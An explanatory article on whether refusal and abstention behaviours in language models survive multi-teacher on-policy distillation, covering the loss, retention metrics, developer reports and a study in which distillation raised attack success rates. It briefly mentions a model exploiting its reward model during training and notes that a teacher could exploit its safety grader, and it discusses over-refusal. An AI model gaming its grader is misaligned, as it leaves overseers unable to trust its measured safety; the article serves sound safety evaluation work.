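# Do learned safety constraints survive when specialist policies are distilled into one model?

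## What is a learned safety constraint, and how are specialists distilled into one model?

Policy distillation trains one neural network to imitate other trained networks. In 2026 several developers of large language models adopted it for the last stage of training. They first train separate specialist models, for example for mathematics, coding and safety. Then they train a single model to imitate each specialist on the kind of request that specialist handles best, and they release only that model. It is not yet known whether the released model refuses dangerous requests as reliably as the safety specialist did. The question matters in practice because most of the specialists are trained for something other than safety.

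A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action in a given situation. For a program that plays a video game, the situation is the screen and the actions are joystick moves. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. It generates refusals the same way it generates any other text.

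### What a policy can learn not to do

A learned safety constraint is a limit on behaviour that a policy acquired in training. The best-known example is refusing harmful requests. A program can't check a refusal the way it checks a sum, so Xiaomi's developers had a second language model grade answers for safety against detailed rubrics and reference answers, and they used the grades as the training reward (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). Evaluators usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so evaluators also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

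Abstention is a second kind of learned safety constraint. When a request is harmless but the model is unsure of the answer, it should say so rather than invent one. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, lists separate specialists for safety and abstention.

A third kind of learned safety constraint, used for robots and vehicles, is a bound on expected cost. The designer assigns a cost to each unwanted event, such as a collision or too hard a grip, and trains the policy to earn reward while keeping the expected total cost of a run, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t]$, at or below a limit $b$. Because the bound applies to the average, single runs can exceed the limit even when the policy satisfies the constraint.

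None of these limits is a guarantee, because training can push the probability of a harmful continuation very low but never to zero. A language model computes its probabilities with a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) relies on the probabilities being positive when it presents the standard loss, which stays finite only if the teacher gives some probability to every token the student might pick.

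If a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time, the chance that at least one of fifty independent replies opens differently is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. A developer could have the model always take its most probable token, which would make the opening the same every time for that exact wording, but a different wording has its own probabilities and could produce a different opening. Because the tendency to refuse depends on the same weights as the model's other abilities, later training on something else can shift it. A real prohibition would have to come from outside the weights, for instance from a filter that blocks an answer or code that removes a token from the vocabulary.

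### From Atari games to language models

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network, or a group of networks, into a small one by training the small one to reproduce the original outputs. The network that supplies the training signal is the teacher, and the network that learns to match it is the student. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, extended the method to networks that choose actions. They trained a separate expert for each of ten Atari games. Each expert was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future score that each joystick move would bring. The experts then played, and the researchers stored the screens together with the experts' estimates. They converted the estimates into probabilities with a softmax that exaggerated the differences between moves, and trained a single student to match those probabilities. The student learned from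 the ten stores in turn, switching to another game after every episode.

Across the games, the student's scores averaged 89.3% of its teachers' (geometric mean), but the results varied widely, with 155% on Seaquest and 32% on Space Invaders. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, reports that the early students matched or beat their teachers, which overstates these results. These are game scores, not measures of safety, but a good overall average could also hide a sharp drop in refusals.

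The Atari student also had help that a chat model lacks. It had a separate output layer for each game, and the researchers told it which game it was playing during both training and testing, whereas a language model gets only a prompt, with no label identifying the task.

*Actor-Mimic* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2015), posted on the same day as that paper, describes a very similar method. The two differ in who plays the games. Rusu and colleagues had the teachers generate all the gameplay. This is off-policy distillation, in which the student trains on material that a teacher produced or that comes from a fixed dataset. Parisotto and colleagues tried having either the expert or the student play. They got their best results with on-policy distillation, in which the student plays and the expert supplies the target move probabilities for the situations the student reaches.

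The theoretical argument for training a student on its own play applies to any long sequence of actions. A student that has only seen expert play makes a small mistake, lands in a situation that no expert would have reached, and makes more mistakes there because it never trained on such situations. In the worst case, its shortfall against the expert grows with the square of the number of steps. If the student trains on its own play, the worst-case shortfall grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

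In *Distral*, Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017) trained a shared policy and a set of task policies at the same time, rather than merging finished experts. The tasks were mainly set in three-dimensional mazes and rooms. Each task policy earned reward on its own task and was penalized for straying from the shared policy, while the shared policy moved towards the centre of the task policies. They used this method because plain multi-task training often gave disappointing results, as gradients from different tasks interfered or one task came to dominate the shared network.

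Language model developers adopted on-policy distillation about a decade after the Atari work. Zhang counts the Qwen team's 2025 report among its industrial uses. In 2026 the version with many teachers spread under Xiaomi's name for it, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports distilling more than ten teachers into one student. Upstage used twelve teachers, *Motif 3* (2026) used seven, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five. Not every team uses a separate safety teacher. Xiaomi names safety alignment among its specialist domains and Upstage has two safety specialists, but the five KAT-Coder experts cover software engineering, agentic reasoning, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge.

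### The three stages of MOPD

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, give the fullest account of the procedure.

In the first stage, developers fine-tune a base model on a broad collection of good answers. This supervised fine-tuning produces a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that can follow instructions in all the domains they care about. Every later model in the pipeline starts from that checkpoint.

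In the second stage, they copy the checkpoint once per domain and train each copy by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. In mathematics the reward comes from a program that verifies answers, in software engineering from tests that pass or fail, and in safety from a graded rubric. The specialists don't depend on each other, so separate teams can train them in parallel. A specialist for safe behaviour will serve as the safety teacher, and a specialist for a skill such as coding will serve as a task teacher.

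In the third stage, the developers freeze the specialists and train the student, which begins as another copy of the first-stage checkpoint. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from a mixture of all the domains.
2. Let the student write an answer to each prompt.
3. Send each answer to one teacher, chosen by the prompt's domain. This choice is the routing.
4. Have that teacher read the answer and report, at every position, how probable it finds the tokens that the student could have written there.
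5. Adjust the student's weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

In this stage, the teacher only evaluates the text that the student generates. This takes much less compute than generating text, because a model can process a finished text in one pass.

In this basic recipe, the student receives none of the safety teacher's weights. It has to relearn what the safety teacher learned in the second stage from that teacher's probabilities, and only on the prompts routed to that teacher. The mix of prompts therefore affects how much safety training the student gets. Ma and colleagues, whose main experiment had no safety domain, gave 35% of each batch to mathematics, 35% to instruction following and 30% to software engineering. A domain's share of prompts can also differ from its token share, the fraction of all tokens in the training loss that come from that domain, because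 some domains call for far longer answers than others.

Developers vary the method. Upstage adds a round of joint reinforcement learning, mostly on science and mathematics, before it trains the specialists. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) starts the student from the average of the specialists' weights, so its student inherits from them directly. In most versions, the teachers and student descend from one checkpoint, so their probabilities start out close together. Ma and colleagues consider this critical for stable training.

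### The loss

To compare the student with its teacher, most MOPD methods use the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL. It measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, averaged over the student's own choices. Ma and colleagues compute it at each position of the student's answer and take the mean:

$$D_t=\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v)\,\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(v)-\log\pi_T(v)\bigr],\qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{D_1+D_2+\dots+D_n}{n}\right]$$

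Here $D_t$ is the divergence at position $t$, $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and the student's answers to them. The student is $\pi_\theta$, and the teacher selected by routing is $\pi_T$. Both probabilities depend on the prompt and on the answer up to that position. $D_t$ is zero when student and teacher agree exactly and positive otherwise.

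Computing that sum for every position is expensive. The vocabulary of Solar Open 2, for instance, has 196,608 tokens. A cheaper form follows from the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change. Differentiating $\pi_\theta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_T)$ gives $(\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_T)+1)\,\nabla\pi_\theta$. The "+1" drops out when one sums over the vocabulary, because probabilities always add up to one and so their changes add up to zero. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, what remains is an average over tokens that the student itself would draw, and one drawn token $y_t$ is enough for an estimate. The training step then moves the weights along

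$$\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t),\qquad \hat{A}_t=\log\pi_T(y_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$$

This has the form of a policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning. There, $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage, a number whose sign determines whether the update makes the chosen action more or less likely. Here, the advantage is the log probability of the token under the teacher minus its log probability under the student, so it is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. Existing reinforcement learning software can run this update with almost no change.

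Zhang notes that the one-token estimate is correct on average for the divergence at a given position, but leaves out how the choice of that token affects the divergence later in the answer. If an opening word leads to a harmful paragraph, its advantage therefore reflects only the teacher's score for that word at that point, and not the harmful sentences that follow.

Developers disagree on whether the sampled token is enough to estimate the divergence between student and teacher. The Motif team uses only the routed teacher's log probability for each token the student sampled. DeepSeek found that such estimates vary too much and often make training unstable, so it computes the sum over the full vocabulary, as does Upstage. Developers also disagree on whether to add a reward. Xiaomi combines the teacher's signal with a score for whether the final answer was right. Upstage uses the divergence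 alone because it considers each specialist's reward already implicit in its probabilities, and it accepts that the student then has little room to surpass its teachers. Under Upstage's approach, a student learning from a safety teacher is trained to match all of that teacher's behaviour, including any mistaken answers to harmful requests.

### One token, worked through

Take a harmful request and pretend that the first token of the reply can only be "refuse" or "comply". The student refuses with probability 0.60 and the safety teacher with probability 0.98. With natural logarithms, which give the result in units called nats, the reverse KL is

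$$0.60\,\ln\frac{0.60}{0.98}+0.40\,\ln\frac{0.40}{0.02}\approx -0.29+1.20\approx 0.90$$

Nearly all of this divergence comes from the second term, which covers the 40% of cases in which the student does what the teacher almost never does. Classical distillation on a fixed set of teacher answers averages over the teacher's choices instead, which would give only 0.42. Reverse KL gives a larger penalty here because it weights each disagreement by how often the student commits it.

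In the form of the loss that takes less compute, the student draws one token, and the update depends on which token it draws. The last column of the table shows the resulting push on the log-odds of refusing, which is the advantage times the derivative of the drawn token's log probability with respect to those log-odds.

| Token drawn | Student | Teacher | Advantage | Push towards refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
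| refuse | 0.60 | 0.98 | +0.49 | +0.20 |
| comply | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 | +1.80 |

Either draw makes refusal more likely, but drawing "comply" has about nine times the effect. The average over many draws is about 0.84, which a full-vocabulary calculation would give every time. The gap between 0.20 and 1.80 is a very small example of the variance that DeepSeek objects to. Ma and colleagues limit this variance by restricting advantages to between −5 and 5. If the teacher complied only one time in a thousand, the advantage of a drawn "comply" would be about −6.0, and their limit would raise it to −5.

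The push weakens as the student improves. In this toy case, the average push falls from 0.84 at the start to about 0.012 once the student refuses with probability 0.97, one percentage point below the teacher. The push is then about seventy times weaker, while training on mathematics and code continues at whatever strength it has.

With only two tokens, any probability that "comply" loses must go to "refuse". A real vocabulary has a hundred thousand tokens or more, and a negative advantage lowers the probability of the token the student sampled without, as Zhang points out, indicating which token should replace it. Some of the freed probability can therefore go to other ways of complying. A full-vocabulary loss avoids this because the student also learns which tokens the teacher would have preferred.

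### Interference, and the case for distilling

Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them. Negative transfer is a drop in performance on one task caused by training on another, measured against a student trained on the first task alone. Gradient conflict occurs when the loss gradients of two tasks have a negative inner product, so a small gradient descent step on one task increases the other's loss.

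MOPD's advocates present it as a way to avoid such damage, and they compare it with older ways of combining many skills in one model. Joint reinforcement learning pools the prompts of all domains into one run. The training signals then interfere, and Xiaomi's developers describe a "see-saw" in which one skill improves as another declines. Training the domains one after another avoids this interference, but the model may lose what it learned early as it learns later subjects, which is a risk for safety constraints if they are trained first. Averaging the specialists' weights needs no further training, but the KAT-Coder team objects that it can disrupt the internal structure on which each expert's skill depends, and Ma and colleagues call the merged models unstable. Fine-tuning the student on answers written by the teachers brings back the off-policy problem, since the student gets no guidance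 in the situations its own outputs create.

Training separate teachers also has an organisational advantage, which may matter as much as the technical ones. A safety team can change its rubric and retrain its own specialist without involving the mathematics team. Under joint training, changing one domain's reward means restarting the whole run.

Whether distillation has to be on-policy is disputed. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites work in which carefully tuned off-policy distillation matched MOPD and weight merging recovered most of the gains. *Branch and Consolidate* cites Xie and colleagues as showing that fine-tuning on filtered specialist answers can recover most of the gain when the specialists have stayed close to the student. All the evidence on both sides concerns skills such as mathematics and coding, so it applies to refusals only by analogy.

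The case for MOPD is strongest for the second stage, where the specialists are separate and cannot harm each other. In the third stage, prompts from every domain update a single student's weights together. The KAT-Coder team expects reverse KL to reduce the resulting interference because it concentrates the student on tokens to which its teacher assigns high probability, but this reasoning does not imply that the interference disappears. Distillation can also erode what the student learned earlier. NVIDIA counters this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher for areas that no specialist covers. If a developer trains no safety specialist, such a fallback may be the only part of the loss that protects the refusals learned in the first stage.

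## How is retention measured, and what do published models report?

To measure how much of the safety specialist's training the final model retains, an evaluator needs the refusal rates of four models: the student before distillation, the safety specialist, a student distilled from that specialist alone, and the multi-task student distilled from all the specialists. The multi-task student's refusal rate isn't enough by itself, because the student may have refused most harmful requests before distillation, or the specialist may have been weak.

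The gap between the starting student and the safety teacher measures how much the student had to learn. The single-teacher student shows how much of that gap distillation closes when no other task is trained into the same weights. The difference between that student and the multi-task student measures negative transfer, provided both got the same amount of training on the same safety prompts. If the multi-task student got less, the difference would also include the effect of less safety training.

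### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator puts 300 harmful prompts to each model and gets these made-up results:

| Model | Refuses | Does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 70% | 30% |
| Safety teacher | 96% | 4% |
| Student of the safety teacher alone | 92% | 8% |
| Multi-task student | 84% | 16% |

The last column is the attack success rate if every reply other than a refusal is harmful. But some of those replies are useless or evasive, so the true rate would be lower.

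The safety teacher's refusal rate is 26 points above the starting student's, and the multi-task student's is 14 points above it. The multi-task student therefore recovers

$$\frac{84-70}{96-70}\approx 0.54$$

of the available gain, while the single-teacher student recovers 0.85. Of the 12 points between the teacher and the multi-task student, 4 disappear even when the safety teacher is the only teacher. The other 8 are negative transfer.

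This multi-task student refuses 88% as often as its teacher, recovers 54% of the gain, and fails to refuse four times as often. A developer could accurately report any of these figures. The share of the gain best measures how well the distillation worked, but the fourfold increase in failures to refuse is more relevant to anyone worried about misuse of the released model.

All of these figures are estimates, and another 300 prompts would give somewhat different ones. If the two students answer independent samples of prompts, the standard error of the difference between them is

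$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times0.08}{300}+\frac{0.84\times0.16}{300}}\approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 points. The 8 points of negative transfer are about three standard errors from zero, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 13 points. The share of the gain is less certain, because its denominator is an estimate too. Its standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 35% and 73%.

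Giving both students the same prompts reduces the standard error of the comparison. Say the single-teacher student refuses 30 prompts that the multi-task student answers, and the multi-task student refuses 6 that the single-teacher student answers. The difference is still 24 prompts, or 8 points, but the standard error falls to 1.9 because the prompts on which the students agree no longer add noise. Reflection, which makes the open-weight model Beam, uses a version of this method to compare models in development. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes drawing 10,000 random resamples of the test tasks, keeping the two models' results on each task together, to see how much the difference varies. Reflection also warns that the resulting interval leaves out systematic grading errors and the variation between training runs. Variation between runs matters for a claim of negative transfer.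 If a second run of the same distillation could produce 88% rather than 84%, adding test prompts won't reveal it, so the developer has to train the student more than once.

The share of the gain also becomes meaningless when there was little to gain. If the starting student already refused 94% of 300 prompts and the teacher 96%, a change on three prompts would move the share by 50 percentage points. Refusal rates may often start this close, depending on which checkpoint counts as "before distillation". Beam's student, for example, began close to its teachers because it had already trained on both experts' fine-tuning data and on answers sampled from them. With such a student, the evaluator should report the raw rates and not rely on the share.

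### Over-refusal

The attack success rate doesn't show whether a student has become worse at recognizing harmful requests or more willing to answer all requests. The safety teacher in the example might refuse 96% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones, while two students each refuse 84% of harmful prompts. If the first student refuses 5.5% of harmless prompts, it still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones as well as the teacher did, but refuses both less often. The second student has lost some of that ability if it still refuses 20% of harmless prompts.

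Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgements of this kind, puts a number on that ability:

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, $F$ is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The teacher and the student that refuses 5.5% of harmless prompts both score about 2.6, while the student that refuses 20% scores about 1.8. Judged by attack success rate alone, the two students would appear equally damaged.

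The second rate is informative only if the harmless set includes requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer process. Almost any model will answer a request for a pancake recipe, so a set made up only of such requests would miss over-refusal.

### Similar wording and different decisions

Developers already monitor how close the student is to its teacher during distillation, because the loss measures this. But the loss is a poor measure of whether the two make the same decisions. In the earlier example, the student opens its reply with a refusal with probability 0.60 and the teacher with probability 0.98, a divergence of 0.90 nats. If the reply is 200 tokens long and the two models' predictions are identical on the other 199, the average divergence per token is 0.0045 nats. Ma and colleagues measured about 0.04 between the student and its mathematics teacher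 at the start of training, before the student had learned anything from that teacher. By this measure, a student that starts to comply 40% of the time would look about nine times closer to its safety teacher than their untrained student was to its mathematics teacher.

The average can also overstate how much behavior differs, because two models that refuse the same request in different words may diverge at nearly every token.

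A better method is to label each reply as a refusal or a compliance and count the prompts on which student and teacher differ. Overall refusal rates don't determine that count. In the worked example, the teacher refuses 288 prompts and the multi-task student refuses 252. They could disagree on as few as 36 prompts, if the student answers 36 that the teacher refused and matches it on the rest. They could disagree on as many as 60, if the student answers 48 that the teacher refused and refuses the 12 that the teacher answered. A developer who wants to repair the student needs to know which prompts changed, particularly if they cluster in one kind of harm.

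The labels depend on a grader, usually another language model, and it should not be the grader that rewarded the safety teacher in training, because a model can learn to exploit its grader. In an early version of Beam's training for helpful conversation, scores peaked and then collapsed as the model exploited the reward model. If a safety teacher exploited its grader in a similar way, its 96% would be inflated, and a student that did not learn the same exploit would seem to have lost a safety constraint that the teacher never had.

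Teacher and student also need the same test settings, including the prompt template and the amount of reasoning allowed before answering. Reflection found that reasoning effort affects abstention. Before it trained its model to decline questions it could not answer reliably, the model gave wrong answers at high effort to 41% of the test questions it declined at low effort. After that training, the figure was 12%. An evaluator who tested the teacher at low effort and the student at high effort could therefore mistake the effect of the setting for a loss caused by distillation.

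### How well skills survive

The most detailed retention figures come from Ma and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The experiment had no safety domain. They score each method by its share of the available gain, as in the worked example, with 0 for the starting student and 1 for the specialist. The last column below is their average across domains, and the other columns are calculated from their benchmark results.

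| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| Fine-tuning on the teachers' answers | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| Sequential reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
| Weight averaging | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

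Task arithmetic is a form of weight merging that adds each specialist's changes to the shared starting weights, instead of averaging the finished models.

MOPD ranks first and has the most even results across domains, but its lead over joint reinforcement learning is less secure than it looks from the averages. More than half of that lead comes from software engineering, where the MOPD student solved 50.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the jointly trained model solved 48.8%. The difference is eight tasks, or 1.6 percentage points. Ma and colleagues ran each task once, and the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points if the two results are independent. The gap between MOPD and weight averaging is far too large to be due to chance.

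Averages within a domain also hide variation. Ma and colleagues tested mathematics on the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American contest for school students. The MOPD student recovered 64% of the specialist's gain on the 2025 contest and 118% on the 2026 contest, which together give the 0.91 in the table. Each edition has only 30 problems, so some of the difference may be luck. A safety average over many kinds of harm could hide a similar spread, and weak retention in one category would matter more than strong retention in another.

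The row for sequential training bears on the worry that a model will forget whatever it learned first. Ma and colleagues trained instruction following first, then mathematics, then software engineering. Instruction following kept 98% of its gain through both later stages, while mathematics reached only 57% and declined during the software stage. Early training can evidently survive, and what follows it may matter more than how early it came. It is still unknown whether refusals would behave like instruction following or like mathematics.

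Ma and colleagues used a second round of distillation to test what happens to a skill that has no teacher. They trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from the finished student, then distilled those two back into it. This round included no software engineering training, and the student's score in that subject went from 50.4% to 50.2%, a difference of one task. The result is encouraging for a developer who hopes that refusals will last through distillation on other subjects, but it comes from a single run, and the student had learned software engineering from a specialist only one round earlier.

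The choice of teacher made the largest difference. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, which was much larger and better at mathematics but was not derived from the student's checkpoint. Its per-token divergence from the student began at about 0.19 nats, compared with 0.04 for the specialist. With the one-token loss, the student finished slightly worse at mathematics than it had started. With a loss computed over the teacher's 64 most probable tokens, its accuracy on both contests fell below 1%. Its software engineering score held up at 51.2%, while instruction following got somewhat worse. By analogy, a developer who borrowed a safety teacher from another model family because it refused more reliably might end up with a student that refused less reliably than before, though this experiment did not test that.

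Ma and colleagues did not train a student on one teacher alone, so the 6% of the gain that MOPD did not recover could be either negative transfer or a loss that any distillation from those teachers would cause.

Xiaomi's much larger MiMo-V2-Flash, with 309 billion parameters, shows the same overall pattern, with two clear exceptions. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives scores for the student before distillation, the best available teacher, and the student after distillation. The last column below shows the share of the gain, calculated from those scores.

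| Benchmark | Before | Best teacher | After | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| Tau2-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 119% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 | undefined |

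The student outscores the teacher on several skills, perhaps partly because of Xiaomi's extra reward for correct answers. On BrowseComp, the student started 9.2 points below the teacher and gained only 2.9, finishing 6.3 points below. The web research teacher came from supervised fine-tuning, unlike the teachers for mathematics and code. It may have drifted further from the student than they did, but Xiaomi gives no divergence figures to check this.

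In creative writing, the student lost 3.9 points even though the best teacher was its own starting checkpoint. On four other benchmarks where the starting checkpoint was also the best teacher, the student's scores changed by −0.6, +0.2, +0.9 and +4.1 points. These five results are the closest match to refusals in a pipeline without a safety specialist. They suggest that using the starting checkpoint as a teacher usually preserves performance but doesn't guarantee it.

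The choice of rows affects how large the losses in such a table appear. Ma and colleagues also published results for MiMo-V2-Flash, but only for teachers trained with reinforcement learning, which leaves out the two largest losses, BrowseComp and creative writing. In their table, the student's largest shortfall against its teacher is 2.2 points, on IFBench, an instruction-following test missing from Xiaomi's own table.

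### What three developers report on safety

Xiaomi trained a safety specialist, but neither its table of results before and after distillation nor its comparison of the finished model with competitors has a safety row. The developers presumably had some internal measure, since they graded answers for safety during training. The published tables don't show whether the student refuses as often as the safety teacher, or whether it refuses more or less often than it did before distillation.

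The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* gives no scores for Upstage's twelve specialists. Its two main tables compare the finished model with other companies' models on 16 English and 9 Korean benchmarks. None of these benchmarks measures refusals or abstention, even though Upstage trained one specialist for refusals and another for abstention.

The closest Solar Open 2 comes to a safety result is a blind comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 835 turns of Korean conversation. Judges preferred Solar Open 2 on 44.1% of turns and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 26.6%, and Solar Open 2's widest margins were in alignment, honesty and safety. Upstage attributes this to culture, because a model has to know which requests count as harmful under Korean norms. That knowledge is worth measuring, and a general refusal benchmark in English would miss it. But the test compares Solar Open 2 with a competitor, so it can't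 show what the model kept from its own safety specialist. It also measures judges' preferences rather than refusal rates.

Beam is the most informative of the three. Reflection trained only two teachers: an agentic expert for reasoning, coding and tool use, and an alignment expert for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Some kinds of prompt go to either teacher at random, such as instruction-following prompts, which have an even chance of going to each. Safety prompts always go to the alignment expert.

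The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares the student with its teachers on 15 benchmarks. On the ten where the agentic expert is the only teacher listed, the student scores higher on six and lower on four. Its largest loss is 3.2 points, on a software engineering test. The student matches or beats the alignment expert on all five benchmarks where that expert has a score. It received no reward for correct answers, so a student can evidently surpass its teachers through distillation alone.

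One of those five benchmarks, AA-Omniscience, bears on a learned safety constraint. It tests factual knowledge, and its index combines right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The agentic expert scored 0.2, the alignment expert 10.7 and the student 11.3. Only the alignment expert had taught the student when to abstain, so the student seems to have acquired all of that expert's caution, even though it learned coding and mathematics from a teacher that lacked it. Reflection's finding that the training led to fewer wrong answers, not more right ones, supports this reading.

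The index can rise because a model answers more questions correctly or because it declines to answer more often, and the table of teachers and student doesn't separate the two. The table also omits the student's score before on-policy distillation. The student had already trained on answers from both experts, so much of its caution may predate that stage. Even so, the result is direct evidence about abstention in a multi-task student, whereas the evidence from Qwen3-30B-A3B concerns only skills.

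That comparison does not cover refusals, and Reflection discusses the transfer of safety separately. Averaged over conversation turns and kinds of harm, the released model, Beam, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection says the refusal rate is the highest among the open-weight models that offer the best available trade-offs between the two rates. Both rates describe only the finished model, so a reader cannot tell from them whether distillation preserved the alignment expert's refusals or improved on a weaker expert.

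Comparing the student with the alignment expert would also miss any damage done before distillation. The expert is trained on several subjects, and training on one can interfere with another. When Reflection added tool-use tasks, some of which required the model to question the user, the expert began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. Reflection corrected this by adding two graders, one of which also penalized unwarranted refusals. If Reflection had not noticed the problem, a student that copied the habit faithfully would have received a perfect retention score.

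Reflection also tested for what it calls "split-braining", where the student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on what the prompt looks like. Ordinary retention scores would not reveal this failure. It put hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. Alignment behaviour was less dependable. The models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment expert. These tests covered reasoning and format, not harmful requests. If refusals also depend on such cues, a student could match its safety teacher on a standard set of harmful questions and still comply when the same request is written as a coding task.

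## Does refusal survive distillation from a single teacher?

A multi-task student would fail to learn some of its safety teacher's behaviour even if it had no other teacher. Experiments with a single teacher show how large this loss can be. In some, the student already refuses harmful requests, and the researchers distil something harmless into it to see whether the refusals last. In others, the teacher supplies the refusals. Both situations apply to an MOPD student that has a safety teacher as well as task teachers.

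### When the training data are harmless

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) reports distilling larger models into three small open models that already refused most harmful requests: Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. Each student's teacher was a model from the same family with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training data were about 11,400 everyday instructions, such as a question about which percussion instruments are easy to learn, each with a reference answer. The loss gave equal weight to matching the reference answer and matching the teacher's probabilities. The student wrote none of the text, so the training was off-policy.

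The experiment varied the format of the training examples. A chat model normally receives a conversation in a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Some students trained on examples in the template, and others trained on the same examples as plain text. The safety tests used the template for all students, as in ordinary use. The table gives attack success rates in percent on two collections of harmful requests. The last column shows a control student trained on the reference answers in the chat template, without a teacher.

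| Student | Test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | No teacher, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

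After distillation in the chat template, every student complied with more harmful requests on both tests, with increases of 4 to 35 percentage points. Distillation in plain text increased compliance much less, except for LLaMA on HarmBench, and that exception doesn't seem robust. When Budathoki and colleagues switched the loss to reverse KL, the LLaMA student trained on plain text complied with 12.6% of HarmBench requests, about the same as before distillation, while the one trained in the template still complied with 26.6%.

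In the control column, models were trained on harmless answers without a teacher. This did slightly more damage than distillation for Gemma on SORRY-Bench and for Qwen on both tests, so there is no reason to blame the teacher's probabilities in those cases. On HarmBench, LLaMA and Gemma did worse with a teacher than without one, so distillation may have added to the damage there.

The teachers may not have been very safe either. Budathoki and colleagues describe them as fine-tuned, and their fine-tuning of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma in the chat template raised its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 12% to 46%. But the training set contained nothing that even a perfectly safe teacher would have refused.

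The researchers also checked whether distillation changed the students' internal activations. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. This difference, often called the refusal direction, separates the two kinds of prompt. They compared the direction before and after distillation using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction has not moved. The similarity fell to 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for LLaMA in the students distilled in the chat template, but stayed at 0.97 or above in those distilled on plain text.

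A small experiment suggests that the direction affects behaviour. On 40 harmful prompts, adding the original direction back into the activations of the plain-text students cut the attack success rate from 15% to 5% for LLaMA and to zero for the other two. But keeping the direction doesn't guarantee that a student will keep refusing. The LLaMA student that scored 29.8% on HarmBench had kept its direction almost perfectly.

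Budathoki and colleagues suggest that developers distil in plain text and deploy in the chat template, while warning that the practice is unusual and untested on other kinds of data. One of their own checks makes it less attractive. When they gave the harmful requests as plain text, the Qwen student distilled on plain text complied with 57.7% of SORRY-Bench, up from 44.9% before distillation, and the Gemma student distilled the same way complied with 41.0%, up from 19.9%. These two students had hardly changed in the chat template, so some of the loss of refusal had moved to plain text, which the standard test doesn't cover.

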